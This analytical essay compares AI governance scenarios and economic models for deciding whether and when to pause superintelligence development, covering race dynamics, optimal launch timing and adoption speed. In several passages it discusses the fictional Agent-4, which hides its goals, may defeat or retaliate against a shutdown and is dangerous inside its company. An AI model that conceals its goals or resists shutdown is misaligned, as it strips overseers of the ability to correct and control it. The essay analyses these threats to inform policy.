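*AI 2040* has its President choose between several plans in 2029. Besides Plans A and S, thezvi lists Plan B, to gain time by sabotaging China's efforts; Plan C, to use up the American lead on safety, roughly as in *AI 2027*; and Plan D, to race. MIRI's 2025 research agenda presents a similar choice, without characters or dates, between four trajectories that governments could follow. It treats the decision as one about the whole system of control.

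Of the four trajectories in its agenda, MIRI prefers the first, a halt. Governments would first build what the agenda calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere. They could then agree on a halt when they wanted one, and it might have to last for decades. In the second trajectory, the US government runs a national project and tries to gain control of AI development worldwide before anyone else does. The third continues today's light regulation of private companies. In the fourth, countries keep progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

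MIRI considers all but the first unacceptably dangerous. It sets out research questions on how governments could move from each of the other three towards an Off Switch, which suggests that it thinks the moves are possible but that nobody yet knows how to make them.

Light regulation is the easiest scenario to leave. MIRI doesn't expect it to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. Where they go next is undecided, and a frightened government may find a national project more natural than a treaty.

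Leaving a national project looks much harder. To succeed, the project has to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war, keep its systems under control and prevent its own leaders from abusing their power. A government could abandon the project when one of these tasks went badly, but by then it would have told its rivals that it meant to dominate them. They would have good reason to suspect that it was offering a halt to protect its lead.

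The threat of sabotage is unusual because it requires some of the same tools as a halt. It stays stable only if each country can see what the other is building and could damage it. Two countries that know this much about each other's data centres are technically quite close to being able to verify an agreement, even if they trust each other less than before. Plan A combines the two approaches by putting the threat inside a treaty. If a country actually attacked, though, the survivors might be much less willing to negotiate.

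MIRI places the choice well before any committee meets to discuss a suspect system. A government that had built an Off Switch could respond to a memo about Agent-4 by halting similar projects in other countries as well as its own, while one that had spent the same years on a national project could probably halt only its own.

### Slow progress, with no decisive moment

The discussion so far assumes that advanced AI arrives suddenly enough to force a choice. CFG's five scenarios include a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI, but also one in which capabilities level off. The other three involve growing corporate power, competition between states, and diplomacy.

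Without rapid self-improvement, the vote in *AI 2027* would be much less urgent. At a progress multiplier of 1.5 instead of 50, a two-month delay gives up only three months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A government could halt a system for about three months to examine it, and a rival would gain a lead of roughly the same length.

Regulators, courts, employers and schools would each make some of the decisions, and somebody could usually revise a bad one. No single meeting would deserve the attention that the Oversight Committee gets. People may notice important changes too late because none of them looks important by itself. A health service that signs ten contracts with the same AI company may find after the tenth that it can't leave, although it could easily have refused each one. Similarly, in CFG's scenario of growing corporate power, a company can become very hard to regulate without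 ever crossing a line that would have prompted ministers to meet.

A plateau also makes an early choice look worse. In that case, Plan A would have banned new open-weight models, moved most of the world's AI chips and held back a technology unnecessarily. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Thezvi takes the danger seriously but agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A. Alexander replies that nobody expects a government to adopt the plan until the danger is much clearer, and that officials can take cheap, easily reversed steps in the meantime.

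If officials act on Plan A's schedule, they may still be unsure whether their world is like *AI 2040* or like CFG's plateau. Waiting until they can tell may put them in the position of the committee in *AI 2027*, or leave them giving orders to a system that no longer obeys. The table compares the scenarios by who decides and when.

| Scenario | Who decides | Date of the choice | What is already fixed | What the choice changes |
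|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | The American and Chinese governments | 2029, then repeatedly until 2040 | Published algorithms, open models and some hidden chips | Superintelligence comes in 2040 instead of 2030, and officials can still stop along the way |
| *AI 2027* | A joint committee of company and government representatives | October 2027 | China has Agent-2, and OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 | Which system does the research, and whether people survive |
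| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | OpenBrain and its overseers | When OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down | Agent-4 can resist, and two American rivals are a month behind | Whether Agent-4 has permission to run, but perhaps not whether it runs |
| MIRI's four trajectories | National governments, above all the American one | No set date, but before anyone trains a dangerous model | Light regulation is the starting point | Whether a worldwide halt remains possible |
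| CFG's plateau | Many regulators, companies and voters | Spread over years | Existing contracts, habits and market power | A little each time, usually with a chance to revise it |

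## How much difference a late decision makes

These scenarios differ in how much officials can still change when they meet. Let D, the difference their decision makes, be the probability of a good outcome if they pause minus the probability if they proceed. Lock-in then means that D is close to zero.

D can be close to zero because both probabilities are about 0.95 or because both are about 0.05, so lock-in isn't necessarily bad. D can also be negative, if a pause would let a more reckless developer take the lead. Even a small D can matter a great deal, since with 8 billion lives at stake, a D of 0.01 amounts to 80 million lives on average.

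Both probabilities have to describe the same officials in the same position. Comparing governments that paused with governments that didn't would give a misleading estimate, because governments are more likely to pause when the evidence is alarming. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than other people largely because people go to hospital when they are ill.

In *AI 2027*, people survive in one ending and almost everyone dies in the other, so the committee's vote has a D of 1 if we take the endings literally. A critic who thinks the slowdown ending depends on miracles would put D much lower.

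### A vote with and without preparation

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a government could prepare for a crisis some years ahead, for example by tracking chips, training independent testers and making sure a safer, older model can take over. Preparation makes a pause more useful because people can do more with the time, and it also helps a little if officials proceed.

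| | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome if officials pause | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a good outcome if they proceed | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Overall chance if they pause 30% of the time | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Overall chance if they pause 70% of the time | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The overall chance equals the chance if officials proceed, plus D times the probability that they pause. Without preparation and with a 30 per cent chance of a pause, this is 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.28.

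Preparation may also make officials more willing to pause, since they have a safer model to fall back on and know better what a rival is doing. If preparation raises the chance of a pause from 0.3 to 0.7, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 0.28 to 0.58. Of that 0.30 increase, preparation would add 0.14 without the extra willingness, the extra willingness would add 0.04 without preparation, and the remaining 0.12 requires both.

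In this example the early choice matters more than the late one, mostly because it allows the late one to make a difference. If the government prepared and officials then proceeded every time, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.30, barely above the 0.28 it started with.

D also shrinks if officials can't enforce their order. Suppose a system like Agent-4 has an even chance of defeating a shutdown, and a failed shutdown leads to the same outcome as never ordering one. D then falls from 0.40 to 0.20. If the system retaliated, D would fall further.

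Some kinds of preparation would reduce D for a better reason: they would make a good outcome likely whichever way the vote went. If researchers solved alignment early, the chance of a good outcome might be 0.92 after a pause and 0.90 without one, so the vote would hardly matter. A government that wants good outcomes should therefore not simply try to make the late decision as important as possible.

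### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that postponing a step that can't be undone has value if people will learn something in the meantime. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because waiting lets her use the new information when she decides.

Suppose switching on a new system brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.8 and an irreversible loss of 30 with probability 0.2. Proceeding gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a committee that had to choose today between proceeding and giving up permanently should proceed.

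If the committee can wait for a perfect test, it proceeds only when the system is safe. Waiting is then worth 8 minus the loss from delay, which beats proceeding immediately as long as that loss is less than 6. Waiting can therefore make sense even though the committee expects the test to find the system safe four times out of five.

Real tests are worse than this. If a test catches half the dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 5 minus the cost, because there is still a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous and passes. A clean result lowers the chance that the system is dangerous only from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. If the test also wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe systems, waiting would be worth 3 minus the cost, and a delay that cost more than 1 wouldn't be worthwhile.

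The case for delay also depends heavily on whether the loss is irreversible. If people could switch the system off after losing 5 instead of 30, proceeding would be worth 7, and even a perfect test would justify a delay only if waiting lost very little.

### Rivals who may not wait

A rival can make waiting much less attractive. Suppose a rival has probability r of switching on the same untested system during the delay. If the system is safe, the rival gets the gain and the committee's country gets nothing. If it is dangerous, everyone suffers the loss of 30. Waiting for a perfect test is then worth 8 − 14r, ignoring any other drawbacks of waiting, and this beats proceeding only if r is below about 43 per cent.

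Treating r as fixed leaves out why rivals hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each team's caution depends on the others. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

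A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own.

When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a level of precaution s = μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, two teams have a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and five teams have a 20 per cent chance. With more teams, each is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness, but cutting precautions still improves its position just as much.

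Disaster is more likely on average when every team knows every other team's capability. The team in second place then knows how far it would have to cut precautions to overtake, so the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the leader's level of precaution, s, equals its lead. The average lead is one third, so the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 50 to 33 per cent. A leader that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful than it would be without this information, but in three races out of four the lead is too small for that.

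Less enmity between teams makes the race much safer. If two teams that know nothing about their capabilities each think the other's safe victory is half as good as their own, both take full precautions. A greater role for skill also helps, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. According to the reference article *AI race*, the model fits any technology where the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can go faster by relaxing its precautions.

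The model's main weakness is that the teams choose once and can't negotiate. In such a race, knowing a rival's capability only gives a team a reason to hurry, whereas under an agreement like Plan A, each side uses that knowledge to check that the other is complying. The teams also know exactly how much danger each cut in safety creates. The people arguing about Agent-4 disagree about whether there is any danger, so they might take too little care even without a rival.

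### The case for hurrying and then pausing

People also die during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and asks what timing would be best for people alive now. This person-affecting standpoint leaves out people who may never be born. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

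His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the probability that the superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below about 33 per cent.

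Most people who favour a pause want to delay superintelligence rather than give it up, so Bostrom's models of timing are more relevant. In the basic model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year while people keep dying at today's rate. His equations imply that it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the speed at which the risk declines.

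| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is slow, an immediate launch can be the best choice even at a very high risk, because more people die during a delay than the reduction in risk would save. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a hundredth of its value in a year, a year's delay reduces it by 0.2 percentage points. In a population of 8 billion, that reduction saves an expected 16 million lives, while about 62 million people die in a year.

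The results for slow progress also depend heavily on how future life is valued. For a starting risk of 50 per cent that safety work reduces by 1 per cent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of zero. Discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year raises it to 29 years. The best delay returns to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and becomes 4.4 years if people value each additional year somewhat less than the last. When safety work halves the risk every year, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes.

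Bostrom then distinguishes two periods, the time before anyone has a system capable enough to launch and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers can study the real system. In his main examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and very slowly after that. The best plan is often to develop a capable system quickly and then pause for a few months to a couple of years before full deployment.

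If such a system existed today with a 50 per cent risk, and progress then slowed to 5 per cent a year, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 26 per cent. Many of the best pauses in the tables last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which the assumed periods of progress end. The finding that a brief pause is best therefore depends heavily on the guess that most of the useful safety work happens early.

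Bostrom also adds tests to the model, so that officials follow a rule for responding to evidence instead of choosing a date. In one case, tests increase the average delay from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the delay by about two years and raise the risk slightly. He points out that tests are valuable only if officials can and will act on the results. Preparation achieved so little in the earlier example for the same reason, because officials there always proceeded.

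Bostrom's model supports a late pause more than it supports the pause in *AI 2027*. In the model, AI can cause the catastrophe only at launch, so researchers can examine a finished system before then without that risk. Agent-4 is already dangerous inside OpenBrain, so to get the benefit he describes, the company would have to stop using it internally as well, or confine it tightly enough to study it safely.

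### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly that Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations. He also argues that it reduces the interests of living people mostly to the length and quality of their own lives, although many of them care about what happens after they die. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

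Bostrom states the restriction to existing people in his subtitle, and says that the models alone don't support any particular policy. Häggström finds this too convenient, because policymakers may use the conclusion and forget the restriction. His worry is reasonable, but the restriction doesn't make the calculation useless, because governments usually give far more weight to living voters than to people in future millennia. A politician with a dying parent, for example, may find Bostrom's argument very persuasive.

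The best time to launch depends heavily on the standpoint chosen. Suppose the only aim is human survival, and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in Bostrom's basic model. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, that means waiting about 38 years instead of nine. The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, and a higher figure would shorten the wait.

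An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), gave similar results. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If so, the executives and officials on an oversight committee might judge the danger honestly and still accept more of it than would be best for later generations.

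### The case for adopting slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a different decision, how quickly businesses should adopt a new technology, and reach a much more cautious conclusion. The technology in their model makes output grow faster but may turn out to be harmful, in which case some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so it makes sense for more industries to adopt the technology.

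In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, and any disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. Half the industries that use the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce with it. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of harm falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best path starts slowly and reaches full adoption after about 40 years.

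That assumes output grows at 2.6 per cent a year under the new technology and 2 per cent under the old one. If growth under the new technology is 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if growth will bring enormous benefits for centuries, a short delay loses comparatively little.

Bostrom draws almost the opposite lesson from large benefits, mainly because people in his model may die before the benefits arrive. Acemoglu and Lensman model one representative household that lives forever, so it still enjoys whatever it postpones. Their assumption is reasonable for a society that will last for centuries, while Bostrom's better reflects what a 75-year-old has at stake.

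In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a company without regulation gets the extra output but bears only part of the damage, so it adopts the technology earlier than is best for society. They suggest taxes, or a temporary ban in the industries where the technology could do the most harm. These measures would not necessarily slow the training of new AI systems, since the analysis covers only the technology's use. They ask readers to interpret the results with caution.

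### Learning in a laboratory or from use

Gans (2024) makes the main criticism of this model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harm as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans thinks many harms become visible only when people use it, in which case people learn nothing about those harms by waiting, and faster adoption may be better.

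Suppose the technology brings the same gain of 10 or loss of 30 as before in each of two periods, and the chance of noticing harm during the first period equals the share of places that adopt it. The table gives the average total for both periods, without discounting.

| First period | If people can stop using it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, but a laboratory test gives a perfect answer | 8 | 8 |
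| Nobody adopts, and nobody learns anything | 2 | 2 |
| Everybody adopts | 10 | 4 |
| Two-thirds adopt | 7.3 | 4.7 |

If people can stop, full adoption is best, because they get the benefits while they learn. If they can't, a good laboratory test is worth much more than anything they could learn from use. Without such a test, the best choice is partial adoption, which limits how much they are stuck with. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends small experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

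Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. People can often notice these and respond, though some people will already have been harmed. His argument is much weaker for a system that hides its goals, such as Agent-4. Wider use would give Agent-4 more influence without necessarily causing visible harm, so the chance of noticing a problem wouldn't rise with use as it does in his model.

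Time alone wouldn't reveal Agent-4's goals either. A pause in which nobody examined the system would be like the second row of the table, where people wait a whole period and learn nothing.
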